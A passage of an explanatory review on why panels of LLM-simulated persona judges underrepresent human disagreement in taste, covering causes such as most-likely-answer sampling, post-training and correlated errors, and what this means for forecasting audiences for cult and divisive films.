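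The twins differ from one another more than their predictive accuracy justifies. A forecaster who can explain only 5% of the differences between people, and makes a sensible best guess for each person, would stay close to the average, with a spread ratio of about 0.2 (the square root of 0.05). The Megastudy twins have a ratio of 0.63, so a panel of them varies more than that forecaster's guesses but still less than the people it represents. If answers in the Megastudy are as stable as those in Twin-2K-500, roughly nine-tenths of the variation between twins is unrelated to any stable difference between those people.

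### Why taste may be harder

All four datasets consist of surveys and experiments. Some Megastudy questions dealt with creativity or storytelling, but nobody rated a long series of films or songs, so the figures don't apply directly to judging creative work.

Results are likely to be worse for taste. Ahn and colleagues estimate that differences between questions account for about a quarter of the variance in the Twin-2K-500 answers, while differences between films account for 13% of the variance in Netflix ratings and differences between books for under 4% on Goodreads. A panel that predicts only averages can therefore capture less of the variation in ratings of creative work. Its personas are also less likely to include relevant information, since someone's political party predicts their view of a tax much better than their age and income predict whether they like slow dramas.

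However, individual taste is partly predictable. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members to predict how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member later watched the film and rated it. Once the film's average rating and the member's leniency were subtracted, members' guesses had a correlation of 0.63 with their later ratings, compared with 0.47 for the best recommender system. Squaring these correlations shows that the guesses explained 40% of the variance and the recommender 22%, both far more than the twins explained on any of the surveys.

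Both figures depend on information about taste. The recommender was trained on about 33 million ratings, including the member's own, and members could draw on their reaction to the premise or the cast. A film's average rating, by contrast, correlated at only 0.25 with the rating a member later gave it, partly because most of these films came from the site's top recommendations for the member, so their averages differed little. Members later rated about 10% of the films they expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they expected to give one star, so the sample also favours films they expected to enjoy.

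### When the average is enough

Many users of simulated panels never need to know what any one person thinks. A studio choosing between two endings may only want the one with the higher average rating, and a panel with no individual tastes could be adequate for that. Ahn and colleagues accept this, noting that a study of a population's average doesn't have to reconstruct each person.

In the Megastudy, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical question. Peng and colleagues say this is about as good as asking ten real people, but the error of a sample of n people is typically 1/√n standard deviations, so 0.352 corresponds to about eight. That may still be good value, since the twins cost almost nothing. However, a panel of 5,000 twins is also worth only about eight people, because adding twins doesn't remove an error they share.

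Suppose ratings of a film have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale. If panels did as well with films as the twins did with survey questions, their typical error would be 0.7 points. That is small enough to tell a likely 5 from a likely 8, but too large to choose between two endings that would score 6.8 and 7.1.

A cautious user can combine the panel's judgments with those of real people. In *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried this on ratings of films, jokes and books and on music-listening data. Each persona summarised the history of one person in the data, and the task was to decide which of two works had the higher average.

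One of their methods uses the panel only to predict which work is ahead. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm allows 2.5% in each direction. With a prediction of medium strength, the test allows 3.75% in the predicted direction and 1.25% in the other. A correct prediction makes the real difference easier to detect, so fewer people have to take part, while a wrong one makes it harder, though the test always keeps at least half the detection power of the ordinary one. The method does not need individual tastes. It helped considerably with films but could do harm with jokes, perhaps because the models already had information about the reputations of popular films.

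The other method collects human ratings from a small group, compares them with the ratings of those people's own judges, and uses the result to correct the panel's average for a much larger group. Here individual tastes matter again, even though the goal is only an average. In the basic version, however many judges there are:

share of human ratings saved ≤ (correlation between people and their judges)²

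At the Megastudy's average correlation of 0.197, the saving is at most 4%. Benomar and colleagues report savings of up to 30%, which requires a correlation of at least about 0.55. A correlation that high is more plausible for their personas, which came from users' past behaviour with the same kind of work. Wang and colleagues found that survey-based twins could match average effects, but that small human samples were often not enough to turn the twins' predictions into reliable savings.

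A panel's average rating is enough when the decision depends only on that average, the works' averages are likely to be far apart, and the panel has predicted average ratings accurately for similar works. A streaming service that wants to drop the weakest fifth of 200 scripts might meet all three conditions. A distributor deciding whom to show a trailer to does not, because it needs to know which people would like the film, and even a perfectly accurate average doesn't identify them.

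## Why simulated judges converge

Researchers have proposed several reasons why judges with different personas give such similar answers. The best way to test a proposed cause is to remove it and see whether diversity returns. Xiao and colleagues found that adding more personas helps little, so small panels aren't the cause. The other proposed causes are a tendency to return only the most likely answer, the rating scale, post-training, the mix of opinions in the training text, and judges seeing one another's scores.

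### The likeliest answer

Suppose an audience has equal numbers of students, parents and retired people, and each persona prompt says only which group the judge belongs to. If every judge gives the most common answer in its group, the results for one film might look like this:

| | People who like it | Judges who like it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 70% | 100% |
| Parents | 55% | 100% |
| Retired people | 30% | 0% |
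| Everyone | 52% | 67% |

Each judge has made the best possible guess about a member of its group, but every student on the panel now likes the film and every retired person dislikes it. The gap in approval between these two groups has grown from 40 points to 100, and overall approval has risen from 52% to 67%. Differences between groups account for all of the variance in the panel's answers, compared with 11% among the real people. A check of the overall spread would miss the problem, because the ratio of the panel's spread to that of the real people is 0.94.

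The music panels exaggerated most differences between groups in a similar way.

To avoid this, judges would have to behave like random members of their group, so that about 70 of every 100 student judges liked the film. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether models can do this. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. The paper also tested 100 pairings of a demographic persona with an opinion question, asking each one 50 times. In 57 pairings, the answer was the same every time.

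Thousands of people fit the same demographic persona, so if the model always gives that persona the same answer, the panel doesn't reflect their disagreements. This consistency isn't a fault in a judge that stands for one well-described person.

Turning up the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't solve the problem. If the gap is the difference between the model's internal scores for two answers, then:

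odds of the likelier answer = e^(gap / temperature)

In some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, the logits of the two options differed by more than 14. At the usual temperature of 1, that makes the odds in favor of the higher-scoring option over a million to one. A 70:30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

Asking a model once for the whole distribution does help, for example with "what percentage of people would choose each answer?" Jang and colleagues compared this method with a panel of personas on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the distribution of real human answers. The error was 46% for the panel and 22% for the direct question.

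*Distribution-First Population Simulation* describes a similar comparison from July 2026, with characters based on 2,414 Turkish participants in the World Values Survey. In each of 20 trials, 40 characters separately chose one of several reactions to a scenario, and the same model also directly estimated how the population would divide. The most popular option had a 36% share in the direct estimates but 69% of the characters' choices. The paper counts a trial as collapsed if the top option's share among the characters is more than 15 percentage points above the top option's share in the direct estimate. By this measure, 85% of trials collapsed. In a further test with 16 scenarios, which included questions of taste and identity, 92% of trials collapsed. On one question about food, 96% of the characters chose the same option.

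These scenarios had no human answers to compare against, so the 85% figure shows only that the two methods disagree. On a 100-point scale, the direct estimates were 7 to 10 points closer to real survey answers than the personas were, but they were still more spread out than those answers.

Direct estimates have the same advantage in data that include literary taste. For *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books, given a summary of each. They combined these answers with two sets of opinion questions and had models predict the answers of groups such as Democrats and Republicans. Claude 3 Opus had an error of 33% when it wrote out 30 individual answers and 23% when it stated percentages. Thirty answers are too few to match a distribution exactly, but that alone would cause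 an error of only about 12%. Assuming that every answer was equally common gave an error of 36%, only slightly worse than the 30 individual answers.

The book questions were harder for the models than the political ones, and telling a model which group to imitate helped less on them. It also introduced stereotypes. For example, 33% of real Democrats' answers were "very unlikely" when they were asked about reading a book, compared with 13% of simulated Democrats' answers.

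Asking for the distribution avoids the most-likely-answer problem, but it also removes the individual judges. If a model estimates that 40% of people would love a slow drama and 40% would love a musical, we still don't know whether these are the same people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* suggests distributing the estimated answers among characters according to their profiles, but does not claim that each character then matches a real person. Jang and colleagues kept their separate judges and varied the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls, which cut the panel's error by 21%. This is useful for estimating a population's answers, but an answer that changes with the order of the options does not reflect a judge's individual taste.

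Ordinary statistical models lose variety too, sometimes just as much. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), random forests, a standard statistical method, had a variance ratio of 0.72, where 1 matches the human variance, while the language models had ratios between 0.67 and 0.85. But language models may mislead a user more easily, because each judge appears to be a separate person.

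### Asking for a number

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) argues that models' ratings fall in a narrow range mainly because the models are asked for a number. The study used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a new personal-care product. Most people answered 4 or 5. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the customers, they usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. With creative work, scores can instead cluster at the favorable end of the scale, as they did for the AI-written stories that Tutone and colleagues tested.

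Maier and colleagues' alternative is called semantic similarity rating. The judge first writes a short reaction, such as "I'd probably buy it, if the price is right." A second program, an embedding model, turns the reaction into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, which range from very unlikely to buy (1) to very likely (5). The closer two lists are in direction, the more similar their meanings. The method then converts the five similarities into a distribution over the scale:

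share of a rating = (its similarity − the lowest similarity) / (sum of these differences for all five ratings)

For example, if the similarities to statements 1 to 5 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.67, subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.07. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.25, splits the reaction into 0% for a rating of 1, 8% for 2, 24% for 3, 40% for 4 and 28% for 5. Without the subtraction, all five shares would be close to 20%, because any two sentences about buying a product are fairly similar in meaning. Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

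They compared this method with directly asking for a number, and with having the same model read the written reaction and choose a number. The scores below are 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and simulated ratings, so 1 is a perfect match.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Written reaction, then a number | 0.72 | 0.59 |
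| Written reaction, then similarity | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The ranking of products also improved, with the correlation between GPT-4o's average ratings and the human averages rising from 82% to 90% of the maximum that noise in the human data allows.

These are large gains, but they don't show that the judges had varied opinions all along. The formula spreads every reaction over several ratings, so a panel on which all the judges wrote the same sentence would still produce a varied distribution. One of Maier and colleagues' own experiments supports this concern. When they removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompts, leaving the judges without personas, the match to the human distribution improved to 0.91. But the panel's ranking of products fell from 92% of the achievable correlation to 50% (with the best set of reference statements in each case).

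The test was also easier because the products' average ratings were all close to 4. A single fixed distribution would probably have matched most of the surveys quite well. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the statements might do worse on others. Each person rated only one product, so nobody could check whether a judge shared one person's likes and dislikes across products.

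Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the method on other kinds of question. The errors in a language model's ratings had about a quarter of the variance of those from semantic similarity, and it hardly mattered whether the model was rating its own text or another model's. Pichardo interprets this as compression, but a better rater would also make smaller errors. In a direct comparison, two language models chose the expected rating 83% and 87% of the time, compared with about 66% for semantic similarity. Reference statements in everyday language produced the right rating 29 percentage points more often than formal survey phrases.

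The rating scale can't be the main cause of taste collapse, because judges also converge without one. The music panels answered yes or no, and the judges that Kuric and colleagues simulated one by one picked a design, yet both showed much less disagreement than human judges.

### Post-training

There is a simple reason to expect post-training to make judges converge. Suppose 60% of people like a film, and a model says "like" with probability q. Training on raw text rewards a model for giving each possible answer the probability with which it really occurs, so the ideal q is 0.6. Now suppose that further training gives the model a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person:

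expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward is highest when q is 1, meaning the model says "like" every time. Real post-training is less extreme because it usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, and because raters assess whole replies rather than agreement with a random person. But it still rewards giving the best answer rather than a realistic range of answers.

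Human raters' preferences may add to the effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it to "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text to unusual text, but *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists this bias only as a proposed cause.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested the effect on differences between simulated individuals. They compared five pairs of small models, each with one version from before and one from after "alignment", the stage of post-training that uses people's or another model's preferences between answers. In one task, 150 simulated people named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did so twice. For each word, the diversity score is:

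d = average over people of |own distance − group distance| / √2

The own distance is how far apart one person's two colours are, and the group distance is how far apart different people's colours are on average. If all the judges share the same associations and differ only by chance, the two distances are about equal and d is small. If each judge has its own stable associations, the group distance is larger than the own distance and d rises. The score therefore separates real differences from noise much better than a spread ratio does.

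Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Alignment lowered the models' scores by a further 0.5 on average, only about 3% of the human score, so most of the shortfall existed before alignment. In the other task, the judges decided which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues used these choices to estimate the probability that a group held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered the models' probability by 0.08 on average, though a few models had reached the human level before alignment. The Gemma pair did not follow the general pattern in some settings.

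Unrelated Wikipedia sentences, even with their words scrambled, added more diversity than demographic personas did. This suggests that much of the variety a prompt produces has little to do with the person it describes.

Nearly all the "before" models had already been through instruction tuning, an earlier stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This helps explain why alignment had only a small effect on colours. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) started earlier, with a base model, which has had no post-training. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which other researchers had post-trained in three stages to produce the openly released Tulu 3 models. Each version played World Values Survey participants from twelve countries, using personas of about 60 words that covered demographics, values, trust and religion.

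| | Spread ratio | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% | 1.12 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.93 |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% | 0.95 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% | 0.93 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread of the judges' answers but barely changed how often a judge gave exactly the same answer as the person it simulated. Later training stages made little difference. Some of the lost spread was probably noise, since the base model's answers varied more than people's and its average error was larger. Even so, the base model's distribution of answers was closer to the human one than those of the other 15 models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

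*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for base models in three pairs of models that answered questions about the economy. When the models simulated each person separately, the base models had errors of 25% to 27% and the post-trained models 37% to 46%. The post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, as we would expect if each simulated person gives their group's majority answer. Base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models generally did better than base models when asked for percentages directly. Post-training therefore seems to make a model better at estimating what a population thinks but worse at playing its individual members.

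Going back to a base model only partly fixes the problem, however. In the same study, the base models had about the same error as simply assuming that every answer was equally common, which gave an error of 27%. The base models did do better than that assumption on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

Jang and colleagues showed that the effect grows with the amount of tuning. They calculated how instruction tuning had changed a model's weights, then applied different amounts of that change to the base model. The more of it they applied, the worse the model became at producing answers in requested proportions. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 20% with none of the change to 46% with all of it and 52% with 125% of it. Ordinary further training on raw data, mostly computer code, did not have this effect. These tests used tasks like simulated coin flips, so they show a general loss of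 variety, not a loss of taste in particular.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training does the most harm. Ziaei's results point to instruction tuning, while Jang and colleagues found that the error grew at every stage of another model's post-training. Liu found that instruction tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). These studies used different models and measured different things (spread across personas, the accuracy of random draws, and variety in the meaning of repeated answers), so all three could be right. Safety training alone is less likely to be the cause. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* reports that removing it lowered one model's accuracy by 6 points and another's by 2, and hardly changed a third's.

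Instruction tuning does the most harm on questions that divide people. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 20 datasets, using a score that is 100 for a perfect match to the human distribution and 0 for assuming that all answers are equally common. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. This benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76:24. The correlation between disagreement and benefit was −0.94, but this is for averages over groups of questions, so the effect on any single question is much less predictable.

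A statistical breakdown split the overall effect into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied answers. The dataset closest to creative taste, people's ratings of jokes, was one of the hardest. Even the best models often did worse on it than an equal split would have.

### Critics and enthusiasts in the training text

Critics and fans write a lot about films online, while someone who found a film mildly boring usually writes nothing. A model trained on this text could easily learn the taste of those who write rather than that of viewers in general. That would fit the preference for acclaimed films that Jee and Shaw found in all eight models they tested.

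In the colour experiment, people gave varied colours for abstract words such as "optimism", whereas the models chose from a few conventional ones, such as green for "jealousy" and gold for "fame". Murthy and colleagues suggest that the models rely on common phrases, and that people have other associations that they rarely write down. Simulated judges could have less diverse tastes than real viewers for the same reason, if viewers' private reactions are more varied than published opinions.

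But no experiment here tests the suspected cause directly, by training a model on text with fewer critics and more casual viewers. The closest test is Ziaei's comparison of countries. If scarce training text made judges converge, the base model should have lost more diversity for countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh, which probably appear less often in that text, than for the United States or Germany. The base model's spread ratios for the Western and non-Western groups were almost identical, at 1.21 and 1.22. The gap appeared only with instruction tuning, when the ratios fell to 0.81 and 0.43.

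This is evidence against scarce text as a direct cause of compressed answers. It is only weak evidence about which films a model ranks highest, because a panel's answers can vary widely around the wrong average. An imbalance in the text might also reduce the diversity of answers later, if post-training narrows a model's answers to those that were already most common.

### Seeing other judges' scores

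Some simulations let judges see what earlier judges thought. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this with films. The title refers to a 1970s theory that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look even larger.

In the experiment, 100 agents rated a film from 1 to 10, one after another. The films had come out after 12 January 2025, so that the models would not have met them in training, and the agents read a short description of each. Zhong and colleagues varied whether the agents had personas and whether they saw the average of all earlier ratings. These are the typical results for GPT-4o-mini and a small Mistral model:

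| | Average hidden | Average shown |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Nearly identical, positive ratings | Ratings stay with whichever side leads at the start |
| Persona | Varied ratings with no trend | Varied at first, then one side takes over |

When agents had personas and could see the average rating, a small early lead for one side tended to grow until the other side had almost disappeared. The middle half of the last 30 ratings often lay within a single point. Hiding the average prevented this. Agents whose personas had more in common with the film's description also gave ratings closer to the average. This is worrying for a cult work, because the independent opinions of judges who resemble its natural fans matter most.

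The experiment has no human ratings for comparison. Real viewers also see scores before they rate, and their ratings may drift towards the majority too, so some of this convergence could be realistic. We also don't know whether the varied ratings from personas alone resembled a real audience's. In the panels described earlier, the judges answered separately and still failed to reproduce much of the human disagreement, so shared scores can't explain that failure.

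### Ranking the causes

The evidence is strongest for the likeliest-answer problem. Several teams have found it in different models, and asking for a distribution instead brings the results closer to real human answers, including answers about books. The evidence for post-training is nearly as strong, and the two causes are closely connected, because post-training makes a model much more likely to repeat a single answer. Using a base model restores a lot of spread, though not always in the right places. Neither fix can restore individual taste on a panel of demographic personas, because a prompt that says only "student" doesn't identify the students who dislike the film.

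The rating scale is third. It clearly distorts the distribution of scores, but semantic similarity rating may add spread without revealing real differences between judges. Shared scores are fourth. The experiment is clean and the remedy is easy, but there is only one study, it has no human data, and it applies only to panels whose judges can see one another's ratings. The mix of opinions in the training text is last. It is a plausible source of the taste that models share, but nobody has shown that changing the mix would make judges disagree more.

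## Forecasts for divisive and cult works

Taste collapse harms forecasts most for polarizing and cult works, because these works depend on the people who would give them a 9 or a 10. How many of those people a panel fails to represent depends on how the audience's ratings are distributed.

### The shape of human ratings

Film ratings tend to cluster at the ends of the scale. In *Universality in movie rating distributions*, Lorenz (2008) examined all 1,086 films that had more than 20,000 ratings on IMDb, where users rate from 1 to 10. Almost every film's ratings had two or three peaks, usually a smooth hump in the middle and a spike at 1, 10 or both. The standard deviation of a film's ratings averaged 1.97 points.

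A normal (bell-shaped) curve failed a standard test of fit for each of these films. With so many ratings, the test picks up even small departures, but the curve also missed consistently, with either too low a peak or tails that thinned out too fast. Curves with heavier tails passed the test for 69% of the films.

A film can have a spike of ratings at 10 without having a separate camp of fans, because viewers who would rate it higher still have to give a 10. Lorenz could reproduce the spikes by taking a single broad hump and counting everything above 10 as a 10. So a film may have devotees because tastes vary widely around one centre, or because its audience consists of two groups. The calculations below treat the two cases separately.

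Critics and the public can give films similar average ratings but distribute those ratings differently. Dellarocas and Narayan (2006), in *A Statistical Measure of a Population's Propensity to Engage*, collected 63,889 user reviews and 1,392 critics' reviews of 104 films from 2002. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 3.44 for users and 3.35 for critics. But almost half of the users' ratings were 5s and 18% were 1s, while critics' ratings had a single peak. A panel that rated like critics could therefore match the public's average score and still miss most of the public's enthusiasm and dislike.

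Posted ratings exaggerate the extremes. In an average week, only 79 in every million viewers rated a film, and people with strong reactions are more likely to post a rating. A panel that represents everyone who bought a ticket should therefore be less polarized than the users of a ratings site.

Some cult films are hard to predict even with real ratings. *Napoleon Dynamite*, a 2004 comedy, was notorious among contestants for the Netflix prize. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, calculated the winning entry's error for each film. For *Napoleon Dynamite* it was 1.19 stars, the highest for any film with more than 50,000 ratings, compared with 0.86 for the contest as a whole. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because widely spread ratings are harder to predict. But the winners could use customers' ratings of other films, which a panel of demographic personas doesn't have.

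### How divisive works find buyers

Disagreement can help or hurt sales, depending on whether the average valuation is below or above the price. Suppose a ticket costs $12 and people value a film at $10 on average. If everyone's valuation is between $9 and $11, nobody buys a ticket. If valuations are spread evenly from $2 to $18, 37.5% of people buy one. Now suppose the average is $14. If valuations are between $13 and $15, everyone buys a ticket, but if they are spread evenly from $6 to $22, only 62.5% do.

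This is the logic of a model in Sun (2012), *How Does the Variance of Product Ratings Matter?* When valuations are spread evenly and some fall on each side of the price:

share who buy = 1/2 + (average valuation − price) / (2 × √3 × standard deviation)

If the average is below the price, the last term is negative, and a larger standard deviation brings it closer to zero, so more people buy.

Sun tested the idea on 667 books sold by both Amazon and Barnes & Noble. She compared changes in each book's sales rank at the two shops over about four months in 2009, so anything that affected a book equally at both, such as a newspaper review, cancelled out. A wider spread of Amazon ratings improved a book's relative sales on Amazon when its average rating was below about 4.1 stars, which was true of 35% of the books. Above that level, a wider spread hurt sales.

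Clemons, Gao and Hitt (2006), in *When Online Reviews Meet Hyperdifferentiation*, found something similar for American craft beer. The spread of a beer's ratings and how positive its top quarter of reviews were helped predict which new products grew fastest. They argue that a beer does better as the first choice of a sizeable group than as an acceptable substitute for everyone. The same could apply to cinema, since people going out on a Friday night usually buy a ticket only for their first choice.

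The evidence for films is mixed. Sun cites one study in which people choosing between two films preferred the one with more varied ratings, and another in which the variance of reviews had no significant effect on box-office revenue. The evidence that divisive films get people talking is better. In Dellarocas and Narayan's data, films whose critics' ratings had a standard deviation one point higher received about 40% more user ratings per viewer. Films showing on fewer screens also received more ratings per viewer. These are only correlations, but small releases rely on word of mouth to grow, and that has to come from people who care about the film.

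### Missing tails

To see how many fans a compressed panel loses, suppose a film has an average rating of 6 and a human standard deviation of 2.5, and that ratings follow a normal curve. A rating of 9 is (9 − 6)/2.5 = 1.2 standard deviations above the average, so 11.5% of people would rate the film 9 or higher.

A panel with the same average but a spread ratio of 0.6, which is typical of the survey panels described earlier, has a standard deviation of 1.5. A 9 is then two standard deviations above the average, so only 2.3% of the judges rate the film that highly, and four out of five enthusiasts are lost.

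| Rating | Audience | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 34.5% | 25.2% |
| 8 or more | 21.2% | 9.1% |
| 9 or more | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 or more | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The loss grows with distance from the average. The panel's forecast includes nearly three-quarters of the people who would give at least a 7, but only about one in fourteen of those who would give a 10. (The curve runs past the end of the scale, so the last row counts everyone at 10 or above.) At the bottom of the scale, the share giving 3 or less also falls from 11.5% to 2.3%. A distributor relying on the panel would therefore underestimate both the angry and the devoted reviews.

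### Why rescaling is no cure

If a panel's spread ratio on past films is 0.6, its maker could divide every judge's distance from the average by 0.6. This correction works perfectly for the film above because both sets of ratings follow the same kind of curve, but it fails when the audience consists of two groups.

Suppose 25% of people give a cult film 9.5 and the other 75% give it 4.83. The average is again 6. For two groups like these, the standard deviation is:

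standard deviation = gap between the groups × √(share of fans × share of others)

The spread is 4.67 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or 2.02. A normal curve with this average and spread has 6.9% of its ratings at 9 or above, up from 0.7% before rescaling, when the spread ratio was 0.6. Rescaling therefore raises the forecast share about tenfold, but it still misses nearly three-quarters of the fans because it widens the curve without giving it a second peak.

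Real ratings show the same problem. In May 2010, *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the *Twilight* series, had 5,132 Amazon ratings. Sun's counts for each star level give an average of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 1.62. The table compares these ratings with two normal curves that have the same average once rounded to whole stars.

| | Readers | Curve with the correct spread | Curve with a spread ratio of 0.6 |
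|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 48% | 29% | 17% |
| Four stars | 13% | 23% | 36% |
| Three stars | 9% | 23% | 33% |
| Two stars | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| One star | 21% | 10% | 2% |

Three stars was the rarest rating, but the compressed curve describes a book that most readers find fairly good. Even the curve with the correct spread misses about half of the one-star ratings and two-fifths of the five-star ones.

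Someone could instead force the panel's ratings into a two-humped shape, but they would first have to know that the film is divisive, which the panel was meant to predict. They would also have to decide which judges should give the high ratings. The panel offers little help with that, since the judges that Ahn and colleagues examined captured little of what distinguishes one person from another.

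Adding randomness doesn't help either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that noisier answers did not fix the lack of variety within political parties in three simulated American surveys, but stable differences between personas did help. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one participant in a European survey. Their answers varied in about five effective dimensions, while the participants' answers varied in nearly ten. Running the personas repeatedly added variation equal to only 12% of the human variation not explained by the personas.

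### Why a larger panel doesn't help

A panel's maker might hope that a thousand judges would include a few with unusual tastes, or at least that their mistakes would average out. Mistakes average out only if they are independent. Call the difference between a judge's rating and the rating of the person it stands for its error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. Then:

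variance of the panel's average error = variance of one judge's error × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As the number of judges, N, grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. The number of independent judges that would be equally reliable is:

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, a thousand judges are equivalent to 1000/500.5, or about two, independent judges. Ten judges are already equivalent to about 1.8, so the other 990 add only about 0.2.

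Treating the thousand judges as independent creates false confidence. If a judge is typically wrong by 2 points, this assumption gives a standard error of 2/√1000, or 0.06 points, but the true figure is about 1.4. The report to the studio might give a score of 6.0 plus or minus 0.1 when the audience's average could easily be 4.5 or 7.5.

A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible assumption, but nobody seems to have measured the correlation for ratings of films or books. The formula for effective judges comes from survey statistics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applied it to ten judges that chose the better of two AI replies.

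| | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit for any panel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

These panels mixed different models, which should make their errors more independent than those of one model playing many people. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But persona prompts might lower the correlation, and these tasks, unlike judgments of taste, have correct answers.

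Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, comes closer to the case of an audience. Six models simulated people from 12 countries answering 60 survey questions, and Zerhoudi compared the resulting percentages with real survey results. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. That figure includes some unshared error, because an average of six models retains a sixth of the variance of their separate errors. Correcting for this gives a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' errors.

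Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong.

For a cult film, the judges' shared error is probably to underrate it. Jee and Shaw found that a film's IMDb user rating predicted models' preferences better than anything else they measured. Cult films that most viewers dislike have mediocre average ratings, so every judge is likely to start from the same low estimate.

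Some shared errors cancel out in comparisons. In Zerhoudi's data, 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so subtracting one country's percentage from another's removed it. Disagreement between the models was also a better warning sign for differences between countries. A bad estimate of a difference showed more disagreement than a good one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for a single country's percentage. A studio could benefit in the same way by comparing two similar edits of one film. But if one edit is divisive and the other bland, this error won't cancel, because compression will hide far more of the divisive edit's fans.

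### Tests on real works

No published study appears to have run a persona panel on cult or polarizing works and compared the results with real audiences. The losses calculated above follow from measured properties of panels and plausible assumptions about audiences, but nobody has observed them directly in a film forecast. The closest tests deal with popularity, controversy or average scores.

Agah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs*, tested hit prediction at the cable company Comcast. They gave Llama models descriptions of newly released films, but no personas, and asked them to rank the films by future popularity. The baseline ranked films by how closely their descriptions resembled those of the 100 most popular titles at the time. With full descriptions, the largest model put the eventual favourite first 28% more often than the baseline did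 and identified 31% more of the eventual top three.

However, this advantage depended on the model knowing the cast, crew and awards. Given only the genre, synopsis, mood and similar details, the same model picked the favourite 17% less often than the baseline. A strange first film by an unknown director has no famous names or prizes for the model to use. The study also defines popularity by how many people interact with a film, so a film that 5% of viewers adore would count as a failure even if the model had correctly predicted their reaction.

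Ding, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *From Static Analysis to Audience Dissemination*, tested whether simulated viewers can detect divisive videos. Their system classifies short Chinese videos as controversial or not. One agent examines the video, another the comments, and a third examines both. If the three disagree, the system creates simulated viewers from the video and its most-liked comments, gives each a social role, a motive and a stance, and has them argue. A final agent then scores how controversial the video is. For new videos, the system uses comments from similar older ones.

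| Accuracy | With many comments | With few comments |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.5% | 67.6% |
| Without simulated viewers | 69.0% | 61.5% |
| Video agent alone | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| One ordinary prompt | 67.9% | 64.4% |

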